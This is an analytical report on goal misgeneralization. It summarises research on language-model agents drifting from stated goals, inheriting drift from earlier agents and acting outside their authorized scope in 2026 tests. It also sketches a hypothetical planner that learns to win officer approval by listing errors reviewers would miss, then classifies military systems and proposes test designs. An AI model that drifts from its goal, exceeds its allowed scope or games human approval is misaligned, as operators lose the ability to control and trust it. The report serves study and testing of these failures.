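In one experiment, eight language models stacked three to five simulated blocks. They could measure the blocks' heights only with error, but they could repeat each measurement any number of times. Most were not fully goal-directed. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor tower without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat.

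A military planner with this habit might check one photograph of a vehicle when it could have checked five. It would be putting too little effort into the stated goal, but need not be pursuing a different one. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which could be a competing goal, but their tests measured only pursuit of the goal in the prompt.

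Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied goal drift, an agent's tendency to depart from its original goal over time. Their agents managed a simulated share portfolio to either maximise profit or minimise carbon emissions. The agents then received news articles and emails that promoted the other goal but never ordered them to switch. The drift score compares an agent's investments under this pressure with those it made without it. For example, an agent scores 0.2 if the share of its budget in stocks that suit its original goal falls from 80 to 60 per cent.

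With a prompt that simply stated the goal, the four agents scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. A more emphatic prompt reduced drift significantly in every case. The messages worked best when they appealed to being helpful, harmless or honest, which developers train these models to be. This is some evidence that learned dispositions compete with a stated goal, although Arike and colleagues did not set out to test trained-in goals and recommend that others do so.

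They also told agents to pursue profit for a while as a step towards cutting emissions, and then to return to the original goal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of this. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, but in the hardest conditions it was slightly slow to sell those it already held. The agents seemed to drift because they continued the pattern of their own earlier actions, though Arike and colleagues call the evidence for this only suggestive. The length of the text did not explain most of the drift.

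### Drift that passes from one agent to another

Newer models resist the same pressure much better. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), every model except GPT-4o mini kept almost perfectly to a profit goal for 30 steps. The newer models then took over a portfolio from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted from the goal, with its earlier messages still in the context. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the stated goal.

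After a longer first phase in which the models had correctly favoured low emissions, only GPT-5.1 recovered fully within ten steps. Most of the others recognised that the goal was now profit and invested new money accordingly, but failed to sell their old stocks. A planner that took over a target list from a weaker one might similarly add real launchers but fail to remove the ambulances already on the list.

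Such drift resembles the way Shah and colleagues' sphere-visiting agent followed the wrong bot. Continuing what came before may work for most of the text a language model learns from but not when the earlier agent went wrong. If so, the drift would be a learned disposition that fails in a new setting, though no one has shown that this is the cause. If an agent states the right goal but cannot carry it out, that looks more like a capability failure.

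All these experiments give an agent one goal and add pressure towards another. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to looking for a goal that nobody had stated. It tested OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B in small mazes written out as text. In some mazes a locked door blocked the way, and the agent fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When the researchers removed the door, the key became useless, but the agent still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves took it closer to the key.

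The result recalls Langosco and colleagues' agent that collected keys it didn't need, but the effect is far weaker, and the key seems to act more as a distraction than as a goal. About 97 per cent of the moves were optimal, and the agent did not pick up the key in 83 per cent of runs. A random move in an open grid would also bring the agent closer to a key perhaps half the time. When a maze had two equally short routes with a useless key on one of them, the agent picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs, compared with about half for an agent with no preference.

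Arghal and colleagues also trained probes on the model's internal activity, which recovered a rough map of the maze, including the goal square's position. This goes further than Rajcic and Søgaard's probes, which could not identify a network's task from its weights. But the goal square was in the text the model had just processed, so recovering its position does not show that investigators could find a goal that was never written down.

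Companies have released newer models since these studies, and the improvement between 2025 and 2026 suggests the drift scores will soon be out of date. The studies show that a stated goal is usually, but not always, a good guide to what an agent does. They do not measure how often training produces a competing goal.

### Acting outside the authorized scope

In 2026, agents from several AI laboratories acted outside their authorized scope during tests. Goal misgeneralization is one possible explanation. An agent may have learned to finish the task by any available route because, in training, the forbidden routes were closed or never useful, so respecting a limit never made the task harder.

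The same behaviour could be reward-seeking, in which an agent does whatever it predicts will score well, even if its operators have forbidden it. The agent may also be poor at following instructions. Menon and colleagues gave agents one goal in the standing instructions and a contradictory one in the next message. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini followed the standing instructions in every run, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly followed the later message.

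Suppose the hypothetical planner sends a drone over a hospital district that its standing instructions put off limits. The army could rerun the search, changing one thing at a time. If the planner stays out when the limit is repeated beside the order, it probably lost track of the instruction the first time. If it stays out only after it is told that sites in the district will not count towards its score, reward-seeking is more likely. If it still goes in, and goes wherever there are nets, a learned goal of finding nets explains more of its behaviour.

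These explanations can overlap. A planner that seeks confirmations is seeking a form of reward, and may have acquired that goal through misgeneralization. Without runs like these for comparison, a single violation is compatible with all of the explanations.

### What armies are building

The best-known military planning agent is Thunderforge, a US prototype. In March 2025, the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's outreach office in Silicon Valley, gave the contract to Scale AI, with software from Anduril and language models from Microsoft (DefenseScoop, 2025). Its first users were to be the US military commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe, which, according to Defense One (2025), would use it to develop campaigns, allocate resources across a theatre and make strategic assessments. The contract announcement, which MeriTalk quotes, describes agents that simulate scenarios and "refine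 proposed courses of action", so Thunderforge drafts and recommends plans. Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* reports that the Indo-Pacific command planned to use the work in Pacific Sentry, a tabletop exercise against a simulated enemy.

In *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, a post on Scale AI's website, Tadross and Jonker (2026) write that agents will run thousands of simulations overnight to test a plan's assumptions. They also describe alerting software in which a cheap sensor that picks up something odd immediately directs a better sensor to investigate. This software takes actions, but only on sensors. Tadross and Jonker favour moving people from "in the loop", where they approve each step, to "on the loop", where they supervise and can intervene. Scale AI's advertisement *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* cites Thunderforge to support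 its claim about speed. The figure comes from the seller, and faster planning is not evidence about which goals the agents pursue.

GenAI.mil is the US defence department's general platform for commercial language models. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, reported the addition of two more chatbots on 31 August. According to the department, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *US War Dept launches ChatGPT Mil, Grok for Government on GenAI.mil*, ChatGPT Mil handles unclassified documents for planning, policy, logistics and administration, and users can set up custom versions of the chatbot. More than 1.7 million people used the platform in its first nine months. These tools mainly draft documents. If an officer asks one for a supply plan, someone still has to act on the plan before any supplies move.

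Agent Network, which the department announced in June 2026, is closer to the invented planner. Edwards (2026), in *Pentagon Launches ‘Agent Network’ to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management*, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* says the first uses will include "predictive targeting". Officials say people will keep authority over targeting decisions, so the system's role is to recommend options.

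The US Air Force has also experimented with software that proposes courses of action to human battle managers. In Ukraine, by contrast, the long-range drone crew that CSIS interviewed worked from a detailed written plan, and nothing in the operator's account suggests that an AI agent wrote it.

| System | Status | Drafts, recommends or acts |
|---|---|---|
| Thunderforge | Prototype for two US commands | Drafts and recommends |
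| Scale AI's alerting agents | Design under development | Act on sensors |
| Chatbots on GenAI.mil | In wide use for unclassified work | Draft |
| Agent Network | Announced in June 2026 | Recommends |
| Air Force experiments | Experimental | Recommend |

The announcements for Thunderforge, GenAI.mil and Agent Network do not describe how developers trained the models or what they rewarded. It is therefore unknown whether any of these systems learned from the results of military plans, as the invented planner did, or only from general training.

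Some officers want agents to do more. War on the Rocks' *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* argues that the US military should organise agents as subordinates under a commander, who would hold all the authority and bear all the risk. Its evidence includes dozens of agents that the writer runs in his basement to buy underpriced computer hardware, even when he is unreachable. Such agents act before a person judges the result.

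### When a person must approve the plan

A planner whose every proposal needs an officer's approval might be considered only a tool, because it can't order a strike and the officer sets its goal. Miehling and colleagues' definition of agency seems to support this view, since under it an agent is free to choose only the means to its goal.

But the netting error is in the means, which the planner chooses. When the officer asks for launchers, the planner decides where to look, which reports to mention and which photographs to attach. If the planner was trained by reward, training also selected its proposals for their effects, including an officer's approval. Under Butlin's history test, the planner can therefore have a goal even though it needs approval, and the need for approval may even determine what that goal is.

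Approval is also a weaker safeguard against a planner that has learned to obtain it. Suppose a district contains 100 netted ambulances, and the officer would recognise 90 of them from the photographs. A planner that lists ten of the ambulances at random gets one approved on average. A planner that can predict the officer's decisions lists the ten that the officer would miss and gets all ten approved, even though the officer is just as careful. The officer also cannot approve a bare launcher that the planner left off the list, however careful the review.

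The description "only a tool" fits some systems better than others. A chatbot that drafts a supply plan in one answer can do little to influence events, and an officer can check the whole document. The description fits less well for a system like Agent Network, which searches far more material than its users can read and shows them a few options. Human approval is worth requiring because it limits the harm such a planner can do, but an officer who sees only the options cannot tell from them what the planner was searching for.

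## Whole weapon systems and where each falls

A single weapon system can include a recogniser that labels the photographs in a target list, a planner that drafts the list and an officer who approves it. A conclusion about whether goal misgeneralization applies to one of these parts may not hold for the whole system.

When the hypothetical netting recogniser feeds a pursuit loop that works perfectly, the drone's only fault is that the recogniser relies on the wrong cue. From outside, though, the drone seems to be pursuing a wrong goal with great skill.

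A weapon can also go wrong even when every part meets its specification. Suppose another army builds a recogniser that correctly detects vehicles under nets, and a different team writes a rule to attack those vehicles because only launchers currently use nets. If medical units later start using nets, the weapon will attack ambulances too.

The reverse is possible too. If a written rule blocks any attack unless radar confirms the shape of a launcher, a controller that has learned to seek nets will waste fuel pursuing ambulances under nets but won't hit them.

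### Replacing the recogniser with perfect labels

An investigator can test how much of a weapon's behaviour comes from its recogniser by replacing the recogniser's labels with correct ones. This requires scenes, in a simulator or on a range, in which every vehicle's identity is known. The weapon first runs through the scenes with its own labels. The investigator then repeats the run with the correct labels, supplied in the same format and at the same moments, and changes nothing else. If the weapon acted wrongly in the first run but correctly in the second, the fault lay in perception.

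Suppose the scenes contain 50 launchers without nets and 50 ambulances under nets, and every attack hits. The netting recogniser makes random errors 2 per cent of the time, so it labels 49 of the ambulances and one of the launchers "launcher". Three hypothetical weapons use its labels.

| Invented weapon | Hits with the netting recogniser | Hits with perfect labels | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|---|
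| Written rule that attacks anything labelled "launcher" | 49 ambulances, 1 launcher | 50 launchers | Recogniser |
| Learned controller that receives labels and video, but flies to nets | 50 ambulances | 50 ambulances | Controller |
| Planner that sends drones only to nets, with the written attack rule | 49 ambulances | None | Recogniser and planner |

The correction has no effect on the second weapon because nets and the label "launcher" always appeared together in its training. It could have learned to rely on either, and it learned to rely on the nets in the video. In the third weapon, perfect labels protect the ambulances, but the planner still never sends a drone to a bare launcher. An investigator who counted only the ambulances would miss the planner's fault.

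The test shows where a fault is but not what kind it is, because a weapon whose recogniser labelled vehicles at random would also improve with perfect labels.

Parts trained together can also give a misleading result. If the recogniser always placed launchers five metres too far to the left, a controller trained with it may have learned to steer five metres to the right of the reported position. Given perfect positions, the controller would miss by five metres because it was still correcting for the recogniser's error, not because it had a wrong goal.

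### One network from camera to steering

The substitution test requires a point where one part of the system passes labels to another. A single network that turns camera images into steering commands may have no such point, because nothing inside it has to correspond to the label "launcher".

In CoinRun, for example, the agent trained by Langosco and colleagues had no internal "coin" label that they could correct. An agent that ran past the coin might have failed to recognise it, or might have learned to run to the right regardless of what it recognised.

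Investigators can change the scene instead of the label. If a drone flies toward an ambulance with a net on it but turns away once they remove the net, the net was causing the approach. But this test can't show whether the drone misclassified the ambulance or had learned to prefer nets, because it would fly the same way in either case.

Investigators could also look inside the network for a pattern of activity that corresponds to launchers, then alter it during a simulated flight. Networks can contain such patterns, since Arghal and colleagues' probes recovered a rough map of a maze from a language model's activity. But a pattern that correlates with launchers may have no effect on steering, so the investigators would have to show that the drone changes course when they alter it. They would also have to use scenes that show launchers without nets, or they might mistake a pattern that corresponds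 to nets for one that corresponds to launchers.

A third option is to add an input for perfect labels and retrain the network to use it. This would produce a different network, whose good behaviour would be little evidence of how the old one would behave.

For some networks, there may be no correct answer to whether the label or the goal is wrong. An army could still predict which vehicles the drone will approach and retrain the whole network on more varied scenes, but it could not repair the drone by replacing the recogniser.

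The narrow definition covers such a network if it was trained to steer using rewards, but not if it was trained to copy human pilots' recorded commands.

No public source describes any of the weapons considered here as using a single network to turn camera images into steering commands. Helsing calls its approach to Centaur, the agent that flew a Gripen, "end-to-end", but that term doesn't specify the inputs or the number of networks. PHANG-MAN, the simulated dogfighter, used networks to move the control surfaces, but it received its opponent's exact position instead of an image.

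### Three questions for sorting a weapon

1. Did any part of the system learn from data? If none did, goal misgeneralization does not apply under either definition, since both concern what training produced.
2. Did training select the learned part's outputs for their later effects? The narrow definition covers systems that learned to act in this way. It leaves out a recogniser that learned only from labelled images.
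3. What fixes the goal: written rules, an operator or training? A goal that a person wrote down can be a bad one, but only a goal that came from training can misgeneralize.

Public information often shows that a weapon system, such as a drone, uses a neural network, but not how the company trained the network. The broad definition of goal misgeneralization can then apply, but we can't tell whether the narrow one does without the training details.

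An old automatic gun can count as autonomous under one definition and not under another, but the answers to the three sorting questions stay the same. The US defence department's definition, quoted in Schraagen (2024), *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, covers any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention. It does not mention AI. NATO's definition refers to "acquired knowledge" and "an evolving situational awareness", and Schraagen observes that such a gun meets it only if pre-programmed specifications count as acquired knowledge. The researcher David Kaber's definition excludes these guns because it requires a system to set its own goals and work out a strategy.

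Schraagen also argues that commanders would probably reject a weapon that changes its own rules during use, because they could not predict or trust it. That is plausible, but rejecting such weapons would not protect commanders from goal misgeneralization, which can also occur in a controller with frozen weights.

### Phalanx, Patriot and Aegis

Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that protects a ship from missiles and aircraft that have got past the ship's other defences. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), it can search for, detect, evaluate, track and engage a target by itself, then assess whether it has destroyed the target. The first went to sea in 1980, and General Dynamics' *PHALANX Close-In Weapon System (CIWS)* (2024) puts the total at more than 850 systems for 24 nations.

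Its behaviour is strongly goal-directed from the outside. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the fire-control system tracks both the incoming target and the stream of outgoing shells. It can therefore correct its aim by the distance between the two, which is negative feedback in Rosenblueth and colleagues' sense.

None of this requires learning. According to Schraagen, engineers developed Phalanx and the similar Goalkeeper gun in the 1970s without any AI, using linear programming, a method for finding the best value of a quantity under fixed constraints. Operators set minimum and maximum limits for features such as speed and angle of approach, and the gun engages anything within those limits, including friendly targets.

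If the gun were given perfect "friend" and "enemy" labels and obeyed them, it would not fire on friendly aircraft, so under the substitution test the fault is in recognition. But the gun recognizes enemies using limits that people knowingly chose as a proxy for hostile intent, so neither definition of goal misgeneralization applies.

The current version of Phalanx also has an electro-optical sensor for use against small boats, helicopters and drones. The U.S. Navy describes no learned software behind it. If a later upgrade added software trained to recognise boats from images, the answer to the first question would change for that part of the system but not for the radar-guided part.

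Patriot, a ground-based air-defence system, and Aegis, the combat system on many US warships, also rely on written rules to classify what their radars track. Crews can approve each shot or, in some modes, let the system engage tracks that meet the rules. Both have been involved in well-known mistakes.

In March 2003, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. Patriot had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, because of its flight path and the lack of a friendly identification signal. Patriot's operators would have had no reason to fire if the system had labeled the jet correctly. The error came from a written rule, as it did with Phalanx.

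A different kind of error occurred in July 1988, when the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis data showed the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. Perfect radar output would not have helped much, because the altitude data was already right. To apply the substitution test here, an investigator would have to replace what the crew told the captain.

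The rules that led to the Patriot incident were not learned from data, and the crew's mistake aboard the Vincennes did not result from machine training. Both systems therefore fall outside the two definitions, although any learned classifier added to them would need to be assessed separately.

### Harpy and Harop

A loitering munition is a cross between a drone and a missile. Schraagen gives the Israeli Harpy as an example and quotes a description of the type by the analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz. Operators launch the munition into a general area, where it flies a search pattern. When it finds a target that meets its parameters, it flies into the target.

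Scharre and Horowitz distinguish a loitering munition such as Harpy from an ordinary guided missile because the person launching the missile must know the specific target, whereas the person launching the munition need only know the class of target. Schraagen replies that people program the parameters in both cases, and his point matters more for goal misgeneralization. Harpy searches for radars by their emissions, so its goal amounts to "reach a signal of this kind". Its operators choose the area, and a written profile defines the signal.

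Unlike the netting recogniser, Harpy keeps searching until it finds what it is looking for. If a civilian radar matched the profile, Harpy could pursue it as competently as it would an enemy radar. This would resemble the invented drone's flight to an ambulance, but the fault would lie in a profile that a person could read and correct. Neither definition applies as long as the matching rules are hand-written.

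Harop, a later munition from the same manufacturer, adds a camera and a data link. An operator can watch the video, choose a target and call off the attack. In this mode, the operator sets the goal, and the software has to keep the chosen target in view.

Harop's classification depends on how its tracking software works, which the operator's role does not reveal. If the tracker compares each frame with the last by fixed rules, Harop belongs in the same category as Harpy. A learned tracker could follow a wrong cue, and Harop would then fall under the broad definition of goal misgeneralization.

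### Maven Smart System

The US company Palantir makes Maven Smart System, software for finding and managing targets. It combines data from satellites, drones and other sources, marks objects that may be of military interest, and helps staff pass a target to a unit that could strike it. NATO acquired a version in 2025.

Its best-known learned parts are image detectors, which descend from Project Maven. The Pentagon began that project in 2017, and people labelled objects in drone footage for it so that software could learn to find them. A detector trained this way falls outside the narrow definition but could come under the broad one, like the netting recogniser.

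The whole system includes the officers who use it, and they set its goals. Suppose a netting detector marks many ambulances on the map as launchers, and a tired staff approves strikes on them all. An observer who sees only the strikes might conclude that the headquarters was targeting ambulances deliberately. The strikes would stop if the detector labeled every vehicle correctly, so the fault would lie in the detector, although the staff's careless checking let its errors through.

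Officers might also send drones to wherever the map shows the most detections, which would bring in more images of nets. As with the recogniser that steered its own camera, the system would stop counting as narrow only if developers trained software to direct the drones and rewarded it for the targets the drones found.

### Collaborative combat aircraft

Collaborative combat aircraft are uncrewed jets that fly alongside crewed fighters. In June 2026 the US Air Force awarded the first production contracts, to General Atomics for the FQ-42A and to Anduril for the FQ-44A (Military Times, *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril*, 2026). The Air Force expects to buy more than 150 by the end of the decade and has a long-term goal of about 1,000.

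The U.S. Air Force is buying the mission software for its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) separately from the aircraft. Six companies can compete for the software work over six years, and three of them (Anduril, Collins Aerospace and Shield AI) are taking part in the first of two six-month rounds. The Air Force plans to choose a primary provider by summer 2027, according to its *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*.

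The aircraft have at least two layers of software. In *Beyond the Airframe*, Bradley (2026) distinguishes platform autonomy, which keeps the jet stable and airworthy, from mission autonomy, which makes tactical decisions. Bradley is a retired F-16 pilot who works for Shield AI, which makes a mission program called Hivemind. According to FlightGlobal (2026), the first mission software will be limited to using air-to-air weapons and communicating with crewed aircraft, including taking instructions from their pilots.

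A crash in April 2026 shows why the layers should be judged separately. A YFQ-42A, the prototype of the General Atomics jet, was destroyed shortly after take-off. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) traces the accident to the autopilot's miscalculation of the aircraft's weight and balance, and Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* adds that the autopilot was a new design. Perfect target labels would not have prevented the crash. It was a capability failure, since the jet could no longer fly towards any goal, and it provides no evidence about what the mission software would have pursued.

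A person supplies part of a mission's goal. Aerospace America's *Air Force pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft from concept to combat readiness* explains that the jets respond to commands that express an intent, so one operator can manage several of them. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* reports that in a test of Collins Aerospace's Sidekick software, an operator on the ground gave commands for more than four hours, and the software interpreted them and directed the jet.

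An order such as "protect this area" leaves the software to decide which aircraft to approach, in what order and how closely. If developers trained the software in a simulator where every hostile aircraft was faster than every friendly one, it could learn to intercept fast aircraft rather than hostile ones. It would appear to obey the order until a fast friendly jet arrived. Software given an explicit goal can therefore still learn a different one, as also happened with the planning agents.

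Whether the mission software could fail in this way depends on how it learned, and the published evidence on that is indirect. The Aviationist's *AI Agents in Action* (2024) says that Shield AI combines hand-written rules of thumb with reinforcement learning in neural networks. Janes reports that the company bought Heron Systems, which had applied reinforcement learning to jets. FlightGlobal reports that Hivemind also flew the X-62A in the 2023 dogfights.

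Shield AI therefore probably knows how to train a controller by reward, but it may not have trained this one that way. A developer can use learned manoeuvres for a dogfight and written rules for a mission where a pilot assigns the targets. Shield AI's production announcement (2026) describes how Hivemind reroutes around obstacles and responds to unexpected conditions, but doesn't give a training method. Collins Aerospace told FlightGlobal that much of its work on Sidekick is classified. This report therefore leaves both programs unsorted.

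The Air Force has, however, made mission software easier to substitute. A government-owned standard lets engineers move the software from one type of aircraft to another, and the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* reports that two companies' programs, Hivemind and Sidekick, have begun flight tests under it on two different jets. Testers could fly the same jet on the same practice mission with each program. If only one program sent the jet after the wrong aircraft, the fault would probably lie in that program and not in the jet.

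This swap is too coarse to find a wrong goal because it replaces recognition and tactics together. Testers could not tell whether the program mistook a friendly aircraft for an enemy or identified it correctly and pursued it anyway. To distinguish the two, they would need to insert correct labels between recognition and tactics, which is possible only if the program handles them as separate steps and the company gives testers access. Bradley also expects software upgrades to take weeks instead of years, so a finding about one version might not hold for the next.

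### Several aircraft at once

Shield AI's production contract focuses on behaviours for several aircraft working together under human supervision. Defense Daily's *Hivemind Enabled Drone Teaming for USAF CCA Last Month, Shield AI Says* reports that the company says it has already flown more than one of the jets in formation and had them carry out joint tactics against aircraft beyond visual range. U.S. Air Force briefing slides describe the jets as "battle managed" in teams rather than flown. Because the jets fly as a coordinated team, a verdict on one aircraft may not hold for the group, as with a larger swarm.

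Twenty small drones could carry identical copies of the netting recogniser, each following a written rule to fly to the nearest unclaimed vehicle labelled "launcher". If the recogniser mislabelled ambulances as launchers, the drones would spread out and reach 20 different ambulances. The group would seem to be conducting an organised search for ambulances, although no drone learned to search for anything. With perfect labels, the same rule would spread the drones across the launchers. Having the drones vote on each label would not help, since copies of one recogniser mostly make the same mistakes.

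The result is different if engineers train the group together and reward every drone whenever the team reaches a launcher. One drone might learn to follow another that is better at finding launchers, which works well in training. If the leading drone loses its navigation in the field and heads towards a town, the follower would go with it, still skilfully avoiding power lines. Shah and colleagues' sphere-visiting agent made the same mistake when it followed the wrong bot.

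Perfect vehicle labels would not correct this follower, because it had learned to rely on its teammate. The investigator would have to replace the teammate with one that flies somewhere else. In a group trained together, each drone is part of the others' training environment, so testing them one at a time could miss the fault.

Shield AI does not say whether its team tactics come from written rules, training or both, so they remain unclassified, like the software for a single aircraft.

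### The verdicts

In the table, "could apply" means that the system has a learned part of the kind the definition covers, so an error of the right sort would count as goal misgeneralization. It does not mean that such an error has happened. The broad definition also requires evidence that quick tuning makes the system do its intended task. "Unsorted" means that there is not enough public information to classify the system.

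| System | Learned part | Source of the goal | Narrow definition | Broad definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx | None described by the Navy | Written rules and operators' limits | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Patriot (2003 classification rules) | None | Written rules and crew | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Aegis (1988 system) | None | Written rules and crew | Does not apply | Does not apply |
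| Harpy, with hand-written matching rules | None | Written target profile | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Harop | Not established | Operator, when using the camera | Unsorted | Unsorted |
| Maven Smart System | Image detectors | Staff | Does not apply to detectors trained on labels | Could apply |
| US Air Force experimental recogniser | Recogniser | Whoever uses its labels | Does not apply if trained only on labels | Could apply |
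| Zvook acoustic network | Sound classifier | Whoever uses its labels | Does not apply if trained only on labels | Could apply |
| The Fourth Law's drone module | Network that outlines the target | Pilot | Unsorted | Could apply |
| P1-Sun Long interceptor | Guidance based on videos; exact part not disclosed | Not disclosed | Unsorted | Could apply if the software learned from the videos |
| Hornet | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Unsorted | Unsorted |
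| Lancet-3 lock-on | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Unsorted | Unsorted |
| PHANG-MAN (simulation only) | Manoeuvring policies and selector | Training by reward | Could apply | Could apply |
| X-62A agents | Flight control | Not disclosed | Unsorted | Could apply |
| Centaur | Manoeuvres and firing cues | Training by reward; the pilot decides whether to fire | Could apply | Could apply |
| Collaborative combat aircraft, mission software | Not disclosed | Operator's orders, and possibly training | Unsorted | Unsorted |
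| Teams of collaborative combat aircraft | Not disclosed | Operator's orders, and possibly training | Unsorted | Unsorted |
| Thunderforge | Language models | Planners' requests, and possibly training | Unsorted | Could apply |
| Chatbots on GenAI.mil | Language models | Users' requests, and possibly training | Unsorted | Could apply |
| Agent Network | Not disclosed | Commanders' requests, and possibly training | Unsorted | Unsorted |

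## What the answer changes in testing

An army could ignore the verdicts if every system in the table needed the same tests and repairs. There is a reasonable case for ignoring them.

Another invented recogniser makes erratic mistakes in rain and at shallow angles because it learned only from photographs taken from steep angles in clear weather. The netting recogniser's training also had a gap, since none of its photographs showed nets and launchers separately. More varied photographs would help both recognisers, just as putting the coin elsewhere in a few training levels helped the CoinRun agents.

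*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* gives this view some formal support. It proves that if training cannot separate the intended objective from a rival, the resulting system may optimise the rival. The paper states its definitions for agents but extends its results to other systems, and the system in one of its examples only predicts labels. In that example, a human engineer marks pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and every mark is right. The system could learn to predict either whether code is correct or how the engineer would mark it. The two predictions differ only for code with faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. Training leaves the same ambiguity in the netting recogniser, whether we call the rule it learned a goal or a cue.

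This view is right about the cause, but the army has to know which failure it has before it can tell what kind of "more varied data" to collect. If it added 10,000 photographs taken in rain and snow, and every launcher in them still had a net, the netting rule would fit them all. A few dozen photographs of bare launchers and netted ambulances might do more. But those photographs would do little for the erratic recogniser if they were all taken from steep angles in clear weather.

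### Two trials for the netting recogniser

An erratic system gets low scores on almost any hard test, but a system that competently follows a proxy does so only where the proxy doesn't match the target, so testers have to create those cases deliberately.

Suppose the army runs two trials of 400 photographs each. In the weather trial, testers photograph launchers under nets and ambulances without nets, as in training, but vary the weather and the sensor's angle. In the crossed trial, they put nets on half of the launchers and half of the ambulances. This gives four groups of 100 photographs, each with the same mix of weather and angles. To pass either trial, a recogniser must label at least 90 photographs correctly in every group of 100. The table also includes an invented recogniser that learned the shape of a launcher.

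| Invented group of 100 photographs | Netting recogniser | Shape recogniser | Erratic recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather trial: clear, steep angle | 98 | 94 | 96 |
| Weather trial: clear, shallow angle | 98 | 93 | 74 |
| Weather trial: rain, steep angle | 98 | 92 | 81 |
| Weather trial: rain, shallow angle | 98 | 91 | 55 |
| Weather trial: total of 400 | 392 | 370 | 306 |
| Crossed trial: launcher with net | 98 | 91 | 77 |
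| Crossed trial: launcher without net | 2 | 94 | 76 |
| Crossed trial: ambulance with net | 2 | 91 | 77 |
| Crossed trial: ambulance without net | 98 | 94 | 76 |
| Crossed trial: total of 400 | 200 | 370 | 306 |

The netting recogniser scores best in the weather trial and worst in the crossed trial. The erratic recogniser fails both trials with the same total because its mistakes are unrelated to netting.

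The crossed trial also shows what each recogniser responds to. Adding a net raises the netting recogniser's rate of "launcher" labels by 96 percentage points, while replacing an ambulance with a launcher doesn't change it. For the shape recogniser, changing the vehicle changes the rate by 85 points, and adding a net makes no difference on average. The erratic recogniser also responds only to the vehicle, but its rate changes by just 53 points.

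Ten photographs per cell would be enough to catch a fault this large. A recogniser that was right 90 per cent of the time would get at least nine of ten bare launchers wrong less than once in 100 million such tests. This assumes the photographs are independent, which ten pictures of one launcher in one field would not be.

An army that used the weather trial to choose between these recognisers would buy the netting one. This is a practical risk for the Pentagon's Project Agincourt, which aims to speed up the adoption of robotic systems. The project's leaders plan to use competitions, exercises and combat performance to decide which systems to expand and which to cut, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*. If launchers always had nets in the exercises and nothing else did, the exercises would favour the netting recogniser. Combat could expose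 the fault, but only if someone correctly identified the vehicles afterwards.

The crossed trial's main weakness is that someone has to suspect nets first. Covering every combination of ten features with two settings each, including vehicle type, would take 1,024 cells. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, mentions combinatorial testing, which typically covers every combination of a few features at a time. Six well-chosen scenes can include all four combinations of settings for every pair of the ten features. Testers would need many more photographs to work out which feature caused a mistake, and they could still miss a cue that nobody listed.

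### When a better recogniser does more harm

Ngo and colleagues warn that greater capability can make the pursuit of a wrong goal worse, which also matters for testing. How far this warning applies to the netting recogniser depends on how often nets lead it to the wrong answer.

Let q be the rate at which the netting recogniser's label agrees with the presence of a net, and let a be the share of photographs in which the net gives the right answer, because a launcher has one or another vehicle lacks one. If the recogniser's slips are random, its accuracy is

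$$\text{accuracy} = aq + (1-a)(1-q)$$

Suppose a sharper camera raises q from 80 to 98 per cent.

| Share of invented photographs where the net gives the right answer | Accuracy with the old camera | Accuracy with the sharper camera |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 74% | 88.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 26% | 11.6% |

The sharper camera therefore lowers total accuracy only when nets mislead more often than they help. But it can do harm even in the top row, where the overall score rises by more than 14 points. The net is misleading in 100 of the 1,000 photographs, and if half of those 100 show netted ambulances, the recogniser now labels 49 of the ambulances as launchers instead of 40. An army that tracked only the overall score would count the new camera as a success.

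### What a controller or planner needs

A controller chooses between objects, so its test should include at least two. Testers could place a bare launcher and a netted ambulance at equal distances from the drone's starting point, swap the two objects between runs, and record where the drone goes.

| Invented controller | Reaches the launcher | Reaches the ambulance | Reaches neither |
|---|---|---|---|
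| Seeks launchers | 94 | 3 | 3 |
| Flies erratically | 27 | 25 | 48 |
| Seeks nets | 3 | 95 | 2 |

The erratic and net-seeking controllers would both fail a test that counted only launchers reached, so the results would not distinguish them. The erratic controller needs more flight training, but the same training could make the net-seeking controller reach ambulances more reliably. If the drone goes to the wrong vehicle, the substitution test can show whether its recogniser caused the error.

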